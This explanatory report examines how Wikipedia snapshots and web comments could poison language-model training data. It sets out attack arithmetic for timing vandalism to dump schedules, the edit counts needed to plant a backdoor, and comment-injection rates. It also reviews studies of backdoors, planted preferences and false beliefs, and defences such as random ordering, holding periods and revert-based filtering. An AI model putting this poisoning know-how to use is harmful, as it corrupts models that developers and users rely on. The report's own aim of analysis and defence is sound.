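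The researchers used one set of revert times for the whole wiki, so their average is a poor guide to pages about news events. On the invented news page, where bad edits last three minutes, an attacker who knows the hour of the copy still has only about a 1 in 20 chance of getting a single edit into it. On the invented quiet page, where damage lasts two days on average, an edit made an hour before the copy would survive about 98% of the time if repairs came at random. Timing therefore works most reliably on pages that few people watch. In an election, the biography of a minor candidate is probably more exposed than the main article on the vote.

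### Has anyone done it?

There is no public evidence that anyone has timed an edit this way. The researchers wrote that they knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset, but they searched only for the expired-domain attack in two image collections, and not for timed edits in Wikipedia's history. In one collection they found a single domain that matched the pattern, and its new owner was only using it to show advertisements.

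Edit histories are public, so it should be possible to search them for timed edits. If people were timing edits, there should be more reverted edits just before the software copied a page than just after. The method would work best for a large campaign, because nobody could tell a single planned edit from ordinary vandalism that happened to come just before the page was copied.

The known incidents do not look timed. Siri and Google picked up vandalism through frequent refreshes, not snapshots, and the script incident of March 2026 began by accident on the 5th, four days after that month's scheduled snapshot date. The 2023 analysis established that the opportunity existed, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. Their acknowledgment is a good reason to take the vulnerability seriously, but it does not show that anyone had used it.

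### Two defences for the publisher

The paper proposes two changes Wikimedia could make. One is to copy articles in a random order, so that nobody can predict when the software will reach a given page. An attacker would then have to keep the bad edit up until the software reached it.

If copying takes W hours and a bad edit made at the start lasts D hours, the chance that the software reaches the page in time is D/W. The researchers put the average time to revert on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. With copying spread over 24 hours, the protected share is:

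1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896

The paper puts this protection at 89.5%. The real figure is probably lower, because an average of 2.5 hours is hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. If 10% of reverts take more than a day, those alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average, and another 22% take between an hour and a day. An edit that outlasts the copying can count as 24 hours in this calculation, since the snapshot is certain to include it. Even with that cap, the published points on the curve put the average between 2.6 and 7.8 hours, which means protection of 67% to 89%. A smooth curve through the points gives an average of about four hours, or roughly 83% protection.

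The estimate that 10% or more of edits would get through with random order isn't directly comparable to the 6.5% estimate without it, because the two rest on different assumptions. The 6.5% is a deliberately cautious minimum, while the random-order calculation assumes that the edit is always in place before copying starts. A fairer comparison is with an edit made exactly one hour before the copy, which survives 32% of the time. Random order would cut that to about 17%. The improvement would be much larger against someone who knew the exact minute and would otherwise succeed nearly every time.

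Saving pages in random order doesn't work if the attacker can keep restoring the edit. The researchers' calculation assumes that nobody uses extra accounts to do this. Random order also does nothing about vandalism that a snapshot captures by chance, because ordinary vandals don't time their edits to the snapshot.

The other defence is a holding period. The publisher records the current version of an article, waits, and applies any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime before releasing the snapshot. On English Wikipedia, waiting five minutes would catch about 50% of the bad edits that editors eventually revert, and waiting one day would catch about 90%.

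Unlike random order, a holding period works even if the attacker knows the exact schedule. It also catches accidental damage. In a file that comes out once a month, a page that is a day older makes little difference to most users.

If the publisher accepted corrections from anyone, a vandal could use the waiting time to remove accurate text, so the researchers would accept changes only from trusted moderators. This gives those moderators a lot of influence over news pages. During an edit war, the snapshot would keep whichever version a trusted moderator restored, and that moderator might be on one side of the dispute.

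A day's wait also misses damage that nobody notices in that time. The researchers warned that attackers could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators, or make changes that look normal to a human reader. A longer wait would help only gradually. In xcollazo's count of reverted edits, editors had undone 55% within two days, 62% within a week and 70% within a month.

### What Wikimedia changed in 2026

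Wikimedia has since built a new system for producing snapshots, but for other reasons. The aim was to guarantee a level of service and switch off the old export of page text, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025).

On January 12, 2026, the Foundation decided to publish the new files alongside the old ones and to produce both only once a month (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The snapshot due on January 20 never started, and a user complained that nobody had announced the change beforehand.

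Fewer snapshots mean fewer opportunities for an attacker. If each attempt had a 6.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who tried at every snapshot for a year would have an 80% chance of getting into at least one under the old schedule of 24 a year, and a 55% chance under the new schedule of 12. But a bad version that does get in now stays in the newest available snapshot for a month.

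The new system doesn't yet have a direct equivalent of the widely used pages-articles file, which matters most here. An engineer explained on the tracker that only two sets of old files were deprecated, one with the current version of every page, including discussion pages, and one with the complete edit histories. There was no plan to remove pages-articles from the old system. The deprecation notice on the Wikimedia Foundation's downloads page doesn't make this distinction.

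Anyone who trains on pages-articles is therefore still relying on the old system. According to Wikimedia's *Data dumps/FAQ*, that system first writes "stub" files, which list pages and revisions without their text, and then fetches the text of those revisions. Once a revision is on the list, reverting it doesn't change which version the dump keeps, even if the software hasn't fetched the text yet.

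Accounts differ on how close together in time the old system captures different articles. Vigna (2016) reported that two articles appeared twice in a snapshot after editors had renamed them. A maintainer replied that the system writes the lists for English Wikipedia in 27 parts, which start at about the same time but may read the database a second or so apart. That suggests the system captures all articles almost at once, whereas the 2022 edits showed capture times spread over many hours. The 2022 analysis is better evidence because it compared the edits people made with those in the files. If the maintainer was right, though, timing an edit would be easier, since every article would have nearly the same deadline.

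The old system moved to new servers and scheduling software in July 2025. Two months later, its files still followed ranges of page numbers, according to logs in a report of a fault in how the software joined files together (OloffTheMeta, 2025, *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size*). The order that made copying times predictable therefore seems to have survived the move. Nobody appears to have measured the prediction error since, so it may no longer be 30 minutes.

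The new system instead exports current versions from a table that holds the latest revision of every page on every wiki and is updated once a day, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). The monthly job runs on the 1st. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (2025) records a test in which exporting the full history of English Wikipedia took just over 26 hours. Because the revisions are already in a table, a page's place in the queue should matter less than when the table was last updated. That could make capture times easier to predict, because an attacker would no longer need to estimate a separate time for each article.

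The software can also take a cut-off date. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement an Airflow job that runs and publishes the XML dumps* (2023), an engineer describes running it in January 2024 on the Simple English Wikipedia with a cut-off of December 1, 2023. By then, editors had had more than six weeks to repair anything wrong on December 1, but a plain cut-off leaves out those repairs along with all other later edits. For the delay to work as a holding period, the software would have to accept selected repairs from after the cut-off.

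The new exports come with SHA-256 checksums, which let users confirm that a download matches the published file. The 2023 paper recommended such checksums against the expired-domain attack, but they don't help against frontrunning, because the bad edit is already in the file when the publisher calculates the checksum.

Engineers also check the new tables for missing revisions. In August 2025 they found 4,498 inconsistencies among 1.4 million revisions from a single day, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review*. This matters a little for damaged pages, because if the missing revision was a repair, the table could keep the bad version. But the check compares the tables with the live database, so it doesn't catch vandalism that was copied correctly.

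The engineers don't mention random order or a holding period in their descriptions of the new system, and there is no public sign that Wikimedia has added either to the old one. But the Foundation may be closer to having what a holding period needs. The xcollazo count was part of work on a frequently updated dataset, separate from the monthly exports, that marks which revisions editors have reverted, looking back 48 hours. An exporter could use those marks to detect that an article's saved version had since been reverted.

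## How much damaged text does it take to change a model?

A false sentence in a snapshot is one of many billions of sentences in a training set. Whether it does any harm depends partly on the kind of change it would have to make. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of letters. A shift in preference or framing has no trigger. For example, the model might favour one brand over another, or link a restaurant chain with cruelty to animals more readily than it otherwise would. A false belief is a wrong answer to a factual question, such as how many people died in a fire. Vandalism and early news errors mostly risk causing false beliefs, but the most striking experiments are about backdoors.

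### Why the amounts differ

As a rough guide, a language model gives each possible continuation of a text a probability close to how often that continuation followed similar text in training. If F training documents complete a statement falsely and T complete it correctly, then:

false share = F / (F + T)

Only documents that address the same point count toward the false share. A backdoor's trigger appears nowhere in clean text, so the false share is 100%, no matter how many clean documents there are about other subjects. Very many documents correctly say that Paris is the capital of France, so anyone who wanted a model to answer "Marseille" would have to compete with all of them. A new event falls between these two cases because few documents mention it.

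To change a model, a false statement must appear often enough for the model to learn it, and true statements must not heavily outnumber it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, a 2025 paper, followed a model through its training and found that the model was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in the training text.

### Backdoors

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

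The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

Both numbers fit the rough guide. Extra clean text didn't weaken the backdoor because none of it contained the trigger. But the false share was also 100% with only 100 documents, so those runs probably failed because there was too little repetition.

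Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They started with a 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and continued training it. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The backdoor slowly weakened when the model then trained on clean text alone. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

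Ordinary vandalism is unlikely to create a backdoor by accident, since hundreds of pages would need the same rare trigger followed by the same kind of text. An attacker using Wikipedia would need about 3,800 timed edits to get 250 into a snapshot, if each had the 6.5% chance of success estimated in 2023. Pages of random characters are also the easiest for edit filters and bots to catch.

### Does the effect survive later training?

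After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example conversations so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the effects of poisoned text survive this stage. The researchers pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave the models two rounds of clean chatbot training.

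The researchers tried four attacks. Three used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to change the model's preferences and beliefs for every user. All except the harmful-requests attack had a measurable effect after the chatbot training.

The researchers tested smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish backdoor, which still worked at 0.001%. That result doesn't show that 0.001% is enough to plant a false belief.

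The attack without a trigger covered 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. The poison was invented conversations in which an assistant always gave the attacker's answer. If the poison was split equally among the 100 pairs, there were about a million tokens for each, or 20,000 conversations of 50 tokens, which is far more text than one vandalized sentence in an article.

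Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could damage 0.1% of a model's training data through Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of the data for OLMo, the open model whose recipe they followed. Wikipedia's share is only 0.04% in OLMo's successor, Olmo 3, so even damaging every article would not reach 0.1%. The smaller share matters less for backdoors than it seems, because the later experiments showed that a backdoor's success depends on the number of damaged documents rather than their share of the data.

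### Preferences planted through web comments

An attacker who wants more text than Wikipedia can supply could post comments on other websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would reach a training set. They started from about 182,000 pages in a recent Common Crawl release and multiplied three probabilities:

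| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 0.034 |
| The comment is still there after software extracts the page's text | 0.719 |
| The page passes the developer's filters | 0.055 |
| All three | about 0.0013, or 0.13% |

The researchers replaced comments in saved pages with their own text, averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on real sites. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3's data.

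At that rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 successful posts.

The 0.034 may be too high, because not every page with comments accepts them from strangers. In the researchers' breakdown by platform, only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the chance for a random page would fall to about 0.03%, though automated accounts would raise it again.

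Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Ai2's data pool, 0.067%. The comparison is loose because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which the filters discard, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents that remain. Reaching 0.13% would also require commenting on every page that has comments, and each poisoned document would contain only a few dozen words of poison.

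To see how the comments could affect a model, the researchers pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, with poison making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. The poison favoured one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without poison did so 52–55% of the time.

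Before any chatbot training, the poison had a clear effect. At a rate of 0.1% it raised the score by about 20 percentage points at every size. The researchers then trained the models on clean example conversations, a step called instruction tuning, and most of the effect disappeared, especially in the larger models:

| Parameters | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
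| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

At the highest poison rate, the retained share fell from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in the largest. It also fell at the two lower rates, from 58% to 18% at 0.01% poison and from 60% to 21% at 0.001%.

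These results come from poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Wiki text looks more like the version without any labels. At the two largest sizes, almost none of that version's effect remained after tuning (0.1 and −0.3 points).

The largest model in this study had 1.3 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues found planted preferences in chatbots with up to 7 billion, so it would be risky to conclude that big commercial models are safe. The two studies trained their chatbots on different conversations, and neither tested whether that explains the difference in results.

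Percentages can mislead because larger models train on more text, so a fixed rate gives them more poison. At 0.001%, the smallest model trained on about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest on about 520,000, and the shift before tuning grew from 3.0 to 11.2 points. Like the backdoor experiments, this suggests that the amount of poison matters as well as its share.

Readable claims also survive data cleaning more often than backdoors. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this with a commercial model, claims favouring one company survived in 65% of documents, trigger strings in about 7%, and random characters in about 1%. A fluent false sentence in a wiki article would presumably survive about as often as the company claims.

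### Framing through honest Wikipedia edits

The studies described so far used artificial poison. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examined real edits that broke no rules. A group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians had made 125 edits to 115 articles, adding sourced material about animal welfare to pages on restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. The paper used three methods to test whether such edits influence a model.

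One method, TrackStar, gives a passage a high score for a question if training on either would change the model's parameters in similar directions. The researchers took 36 of the group's sections and paired each with a section on another subject from the same article. For questions about animal welfare, the group's sections made up 68% of the five highest-scoring passages, compared with 50% expected by chance. For other questions about the same companies and people, they made up 52%, no different from chance.

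The second method, MAGIC, estimates how much worse a model would do on a question if a given text had been missing from its training. The researchers fine-tuned a model, which means they gave an already trained model extra training, on 236 texts. Half came from the group's edits and half were random passages from Wikipedia. They repeated this with the texts in five different orders. Each time, the ten most influential texts for the animal welfare questions all came from the group. For the other questions, four to six of the ten did.

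Finally, they fine-tuned one model on the group's 118 texts and another on the 118 random passages. On the animal welfare text, the model trained on the group's texts had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) of 8.4, 32% lower than the other model's 12.4.

The experiments support the claim that training a small model on text about animal welfare makes it better at predicting other text on that subject. This is narrower than Brazilek and colleagues' conclusion that a small editing campaign "measurably shapes" how models handle these topics. The random passages were about other subjects, so the last two methods can't separate the effect of the editing group's framing from that of the topic. A neutral passage on egg production might have had the same effect, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test this.

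The perplexity result may be even weaker. The abstract describes the test text as held out from training, but the methods section describes testing both models on the same two sets of text they trained on. If the methods section is right, some of the 32% is memorization.

None of the methods measured what a chatbot tells people. A model can get better at predicting a paragraph about battery cages without mentioning cages when someone asks where to eat. One of the three authors, Gnauck, belongs to the group whose edits they studied, which the paper discloses. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent replication.

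The researchers' largest claim is that the edits have already influenced the leading commercial models. Mainly by comparing how many tokens each model saw in pretraining, they calculate that the effect on those models would be only two to five times weaker than in their experiments. But they measured this effect after fine-tuning on 236 texts, half of which they wrote themselves, whereas all of Wikipedia is a tiny fraction of a modern training set. The edits must therefore be diluted far more than fivefold, and it is unknown whether any effect remains.

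The texts that most consistently ranked as influential in this study contained specific promises, dates and names of organizations, while brief statements of a politician's position ranked lower. A false wiki edit with a precise date and a named source might likewise have more influence than a vague one, though the study did not test false sentences.

### False statements against true ones

Several recent experiments have varied the ratio of false to true statements. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts, such as the fastest land animal. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. They gave it 27–33% of the time when 50% of the statements were false, and over 55% of the time when 90% or more were false.

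Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained two small models on 465 true statements of a country's capital and either 500 or 1,000 false ones. The models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of direct tests when 500 statements (52%) were false, and in all of them when 1,000 (68%) were false.

When around 50% of the text is false, the error rates in both studies roughly match that share. The results look further apart because Tian and Rizoiu made the model choose between two capitals, while Churina and colleagues also counted unclear answers, which made up roughly a quarter to a third of the total. Excluding these, their models were wrong in about 36–51% of cases.

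Other models respond less predictably. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a paper on why models make things up, reports an experiment that varied how often models saw each of two competing associations. In all nine runs, this moved the model's later preference towards the more frequent association, but the average effect was about ten times as large in the Ministral model family as in the Llama family.

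Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models prefer the truth when the evidence is evenly split, by training them from scratch on maths problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. The result depended on whether the errors were consistent. When every wrong solution followed the same false rule, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 48.8% of the probability, so it had no preference for the truth. That figure rose to 59% when the errors were random.

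Random errors did less damage than a consistent false rule even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have given by copying frequencies. When 80% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

Krestnikov also tried a consistent error on real text, using 20,000 paragraphs from a 2023 Wikipedia snapshot. In half the training text, he replaced names by a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models preferred the true version of new paragraphs in only 46–49% of pairs, about the same as guessing.

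For news events, this makes shared mistakes more worrying than scattered vandalism. If ten vandals put ten different death tolls on ten mirror sites, the false numbers conflict with each other as well as with the true one. But when every newspaper repeats the same wrong early figure and the wiki article accurately cites them, the error is consistent, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a model would filter it out.

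### The number and the story

Tian and Rizoiu also used a real news event, the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

The researchers briefly trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model further on text that included 100 passages based on the false posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Fifteen of its 36 answers included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 included the number 183, and one put the number of arrests at 13.

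In a further test, they changed the number and the wording separately. When passages gave the correct number, 24, but used the false phrase "arrests for arson", 58% of answers falsely claimed arrests. When passages gave the number 183 but used the correct legal wording, no answers made that claim, though 42% repeated the 183.

An editor might correct a wrong number in a wiki article, the easiest error to check, but leave a sentence calling the suspects arsonists. A model trained on the repaired page could still learn the false story.

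However, the 1.76% is not a threshold for pretraining, because the model saw the false passages in a brief run at the end of its training, with little other text to dilute them. The experiment shows what a model can learn from false news reports, but not how many it would need to see among trillions of tokens.

### One sentence, two events

Suppose a snapshot saves a page on which a vandal has changed the death toll of a fire. In one case the fire is famous, and 1,000 other documents in the training set give the right number. In the other, it happened last week, and only five documents mention it, including the vandalized page. The table also shows what happens if the developer repeats Wikipedia six times, as the builders of the Common Pile did with sources they trusted:

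| Invented case | False statements | True statements | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fire | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Famous fire, Wikipedia repeated six times | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| New fire | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| New fire, Wikipedia repeated six times | 6 | 4 | 60% |

The damage should be negligible for the famous fire. The lowest false share that Churina and colleagues tested was 10%, a hundred times the share here, and even at that level the models rarely gave the false answer. The backdoor result doesn't change this, because questions about the fire resemble the 1,000 correct documents and the false sentence has no rare trigger. A question that copied unusual wording from the vandalized page might still bring out the false number, since the correct documents wouldn't share that wording.

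The new fire is harder to judge. The answer may not fall between 5% and 33%, even though the false share of 20% lies between the 10% and 50% that Churina and colleagues tested, because their models were trained on an average of more than 200,000 tokens about each fact. A model trained on five short documents about a fire, scattered through trillions of tokens, may not learn the death toll at all. When someone asks, it might guess, reply "I don't know", or look the answer up.

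A false sentence about a little-known event has much less competition from accurate text, but it is also repeated very little. It is unclear which matters more, because no one seems to have published an experiment that puts a single such sentence into a full pretraining run and then tests the model on it.

Giving Wikipedia extra weight makes the false number about the new fire more worrying. It turns one false statement among five into six among ten, and that 60% share is within the 52% to 68% range where the false capital began to win. The extra copies also give the model more chances to memorize the sentence. Repeating a sound version of the page would have strengthened the true number instead, so the choice of revision matters more when Wikipedia has extra weight.

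Later training can repair a false belief if it includes the right facts. Tian and Rizoiu taught a model false capitals alongside the true ones. After further training on true statements, the model preferred the correct capital in 163 of 165 tests. After the same amount of training on unrelated geography, it did so in only 14. A developer who adds next month's snapshot would therefore need it to include the repaired article, not just more clean text.

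Even then, the repair may be incomplete. In another version of the experiment, the false capitals replaced the true ones in training. After correction, the models again preferred the true capitals in at least 96% of direct tests. But in a guessing game that depended on the same facts, they picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. That result comes from three runs of one small model, but it suggests that choosing a sound revision before training is safer than correcting the model afterwards.

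## How can an edit history be used to choose a better version?

A page's history usually contains a good version from shortly before or after each bad edit. Revision-aware filtering uses that history, as well as the latest text, to choose which version goes into a training set. The developer first identifies revisions that are probably bad, then chooses among the rest.

Around 2010, volunteers were compiling fixed copies of Wikipedia, on DVDs or USB sticks, that nobody could correct after publication. *Detecting Wikipedia Vandalism using WikiTrust* (Adler, de Alfaro and Pye, 2010) described a tool that could pick a recent, unvandalized revision of each article for these copies. A training set is also a fixed copy, so the same methods apply.

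### A bad day for one page

Take an invented page about a finance minister whose text has not changed for nine days. Then this happens:

| Time | Edit | Time on display |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A vandal writes that she has resigned, which is false | 3 minutes |
| 09:03 | An editor restores the old version | 4 hours 57 minutes |
| 14:00 | Someone blanks the page | 1 minute |
| 14:01 | An editor restores the old version | 3 hours 59 minutes |
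| 18:00 | An editor correctly adds that the prime minister has moved her from finance to health | 5 hours 50 minutes |
| 23:50 | Another editor changes "moved" to "demoted" | 30 minutes |
| 00:20 | An editor restores the 18:00 version | |

The monthly snapshot falls at midnight, ten minutes after the change to "demoted". The best version to save is probably the one from 18:00, which is up to date and neutral on whether the move was a demotion.

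### Recognizing a revert

The simplest evidence that an edit was bad is that somebody undid it. For every revision, Wikimedia stores a checksum, a short code calculated from the text, so identical texts have identical checksums. To find reverts, a program goes through a page's revisions in order and looks for a checksum that has occurred before. A match means somebody restored an earlier version, and the program marks every different version in between as reverted. On the minister's page, the checksums at 09:03 and 14:01 match the one from nine days earlier, so the program marks both the false resignation and the blanking as reverted.

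This takes little computation, because the program compares short codes instead of whole articles. The comparison may not be necessary, since Wikimedia's own data can already identify exact reverts. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023), which describes one of Wikimedia's models for predicting reverts, includes a sample record with a field for them.

Matching checksums misses partial reverts. If the editor at 00:20 had changed "demoted" back to "moved" and added a source in the same edit, the page's text would have been new and no checksum would have matched.

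Edit comments can reveal some of these repairs, because editors often write "revert" or "vandalism" when they fix something. The wiki software also tags edits made with its undo and rollback buttons. But an editor can type anything in a comment, including "reverting vandalism" when deleting a true sentence. *Multilingual Vandalism Detection using Language-Independent & Ex Post Facto Evidence* (West and Lee, 2011) warned that comments "could easily be gamed", but said most vandals had too little to gain from doing so. Someone trying to influence a language model might have more reason to write misleading comments.

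Researchers disagree about how useful comments are. Adler and colleagues let their software check whether the next edit's comment mentioned a revert, but the software ended up using measurements of the text instead. West and Lee found that the best single clue in German and Spanish was a next edit whose comment was typical of vandalism removal. The same clue ranked fifth in English.

Both teams relied on evidence that appears only after an edit. A detector that has to judge an edit immediately can't know whether anyone will revert it or block the editor. West and Lee measured how much this later evidence helps, using a score that is 1 for a detector that finds all vandalism and flags nothing else:

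| Language | Judged at once | With later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.878 | 0.930 |
| English | 0.773 | 0.801 |
| Spanish | 0.868 | 0.986 |

Waiting helped in all three languages. The English gain was the smallest but probably the most reliable, because the English sample was 32 times as large as the others. Scores are hard to compare across languages because vandalism made up about 7% of the English sample and 30% of the other two, and a high score is easier to reach when vandalism is common.

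The developer of a training set can usually wait, and so can use the stronger kind of detector. However, any method based on reverts can mislabel good edits, because editors sometimes undo them. In 2009, editors reverted true reports of Michael Jackson's death, and a program that matched checksums to find reverts would have marked those reports as bad.

### How long words survive

Tracking individual words solves the problem of partial reverts. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) does this for all English Wikipedia articles up to October 2016. It records which revision introduced each of 13.5 billion words and symbols, and which revisions deleted or restored them. Such a record would show "demoted" being added to the minister's page at 23:50 and removed at 00:20, whatever else the repair changed.

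WikiTrust, the system behind the 2010 tool, turns survival into a score for each edit. It compares the page before the edit, the page after it, and a later version of the page. If d is the amount of difference between two versions, the edit's quality is:

quality = [d(before, later) − d(after, later)] / d(before, after)

The score is how much closer the edit brought the page to its later state, divided by how much the edit changed. An edit that later editors keep in full scores +1, and one that they completely undo scores −1.

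Suppose the repair at 00:20 had restored "moved" and also added a 12-word note about the source. If every word added or removed counts as one, the 18:00 version differs from the repaired page by 12 and the "demoted" version differs from it by 14. The rewording removed one word and added another, a change of 2, so its quality is (12 − 14) / 2 = −1. WikiTrust would treat the rewording as completely reverted, although no checksum matches.

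WikiTrust gives each revision several scores by comparing it with up to six earlier and six later ones, and the lowest score was the best single sign of vandalism. The scoring gives more weight to later editors whose own work has tended to last.

In the project's slides, *Detecting Wikipedia vandalism using WikiTrust*, de Alfaro, Pye and Adler explain that words also have reputations, and that a word gains reputation when well-regarded editors revise the page and leave it in place. In a sample of 1,000 articles with at least 200 revisions each, words in the lower half of the reputation scale made up 3.4% of the text but 66% of what the next revision deleted. Articles with so many revisions get far more attention than most, so the figures may not apply to rarely edited pages.

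Tracking words accurately is difficult. Flöck and colleagues report that WikiTrust identified the right author for only about half of the words in a small sample, compared with 95% for their own method. One of these researchers had helped run the test. Such errors would affect word reputations more than the quality formula, which only compares whole versions.

For fixed copies, Adler and colleagues tuned the detector to reject vandalism even if that meant rejecting many good revisions. On test data, it rejected 92.4% of the vandalism and 19.8% of the other revisions. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each one deleted a volunteer's work, but they matter less when software is only choosing among versions, because the previous version is often nearly as good.

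On the invented news page with a 4.2% chance of damage, a filter with these error rates would cut the share of damaged versions among those it accepts to about 0.4%. This assumes that the filter can use later edits to judge the newest revision. Right after a snapshot is taken, there are no later edits, so the developer has to wait or use a weaker detector.

### Wikimedia's revert-risk models

Wikimedia has two main models for estimating revert risk, the probability that someone will revert a given Wikipedia revision. The language-agnostic model is meant for wikis in any language and does not depend on what the words mean. Its inputs include facts about the editor, such as how new the account is, and measurements from a separate model of article quality.

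The multilingual model covers 47 languages and also runs the changed text through a language model. It is slower and needs more computing power. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* reports that it scored 0.88 on a standard measure of accuracy, versus 0.84 for ORES, Wikimedia's older system. A score of 0.88 means that, given one randomly chosen reverted edit and one randomly chosen unreverted edit, the model rates the reverted one as riskier 88% of the time.

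The researchers left edit wars and new pages out of their data. Leaving out edit wars makes the training examples cleaner, because a revert in an edit war is weak evidence about quality. But edit wars and new pages are both common when news breaks, so the 0.88 may not apply to the pages where a developer most needs help.

#### Unregistered and new editors

Unregistered users vandalize more often than registered ones, so a model can improve its accuracy by rating all their edits as riskier. Wikimedia's draft documentation, *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, acknowledges that the model may be biased against new and unregistered editors. For anonymous edits, it recommends the multilingual model in the 47 languages that model supports. The multilingual model reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

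Work on a related model for Wikidata shows why it is tempting to judge edits by who made them. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that simply flagging every unregistered user's edit scored about 0.76 on the same accuracy measure, where guessing scores 0.5. Their full model scored 0.924. They also measured bias with a ratio that would be 1 if a model flagged unregistered and registered users equally often. The ratio was 5.7 for ORES, 4.4 for the full model and 2.1 for a version that used no information about the editor. Some of the remaining gap reflects real differences in behaviour, and the version with the lowest ratio was less accurate than the full model.

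All these models learn from reverts, which can be mistaken. To check the model against human judgment, Trokhymovych and colleagues asked an experienced editor to label 1,000 Wikidata edits without relying on whether they had been reverted. The model scored 0.932 on the 755 edits left after they removed those the editor was unsure about. This suggests that it had learned more than which edits the community tends to revert, although only one person provided the labels.

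On a news page, this bias could mean losing a correction. If someone without an account is the first to fix a wrong death toll, the model may rate the fix as riskier than the error it replaces, especially if an established editor wrote the error.

#### Differences between languages

The same score can mean very different things on different wikis. In 2025, Wikimedia engineers calculated the threshold at which the model would flag 15% of the edits that nobody reverted. They did this for dozens of Wikipedias, and the published counts also show what share of reverted edits scored above the threshold. The table combines results from Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis to retrieve thresholds for high impact wikis*:

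| Wikipedia | Threshold | Reverted edits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 0.35 | 97% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 0.42 | 96% |
| German | 0.56 | 80% |
| Japanese | 0.78 | 56% |
| Hausa | 0.48 | 32% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 30% |

A developer who used the German threshold everywhere would reject far more than 15% of the unreverted edits on Malay Wikipedia. The model works poorly on some small wikis, but size doesn't fully explain the differences, because it works very well on Lithuanian Wikipedia and only moderately on the much larger Japanese one. Local habits may also matter. For example, if bots on one wiki routinely undo and redo each other's edits, many of its reverts have nothing to do with vandalism.

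Even where the model works well, most of the edits it flags are fine. At the German threshold, nobody reverted about 82% of the flagged edits, because unreverted edits far outnumber reverted ones.

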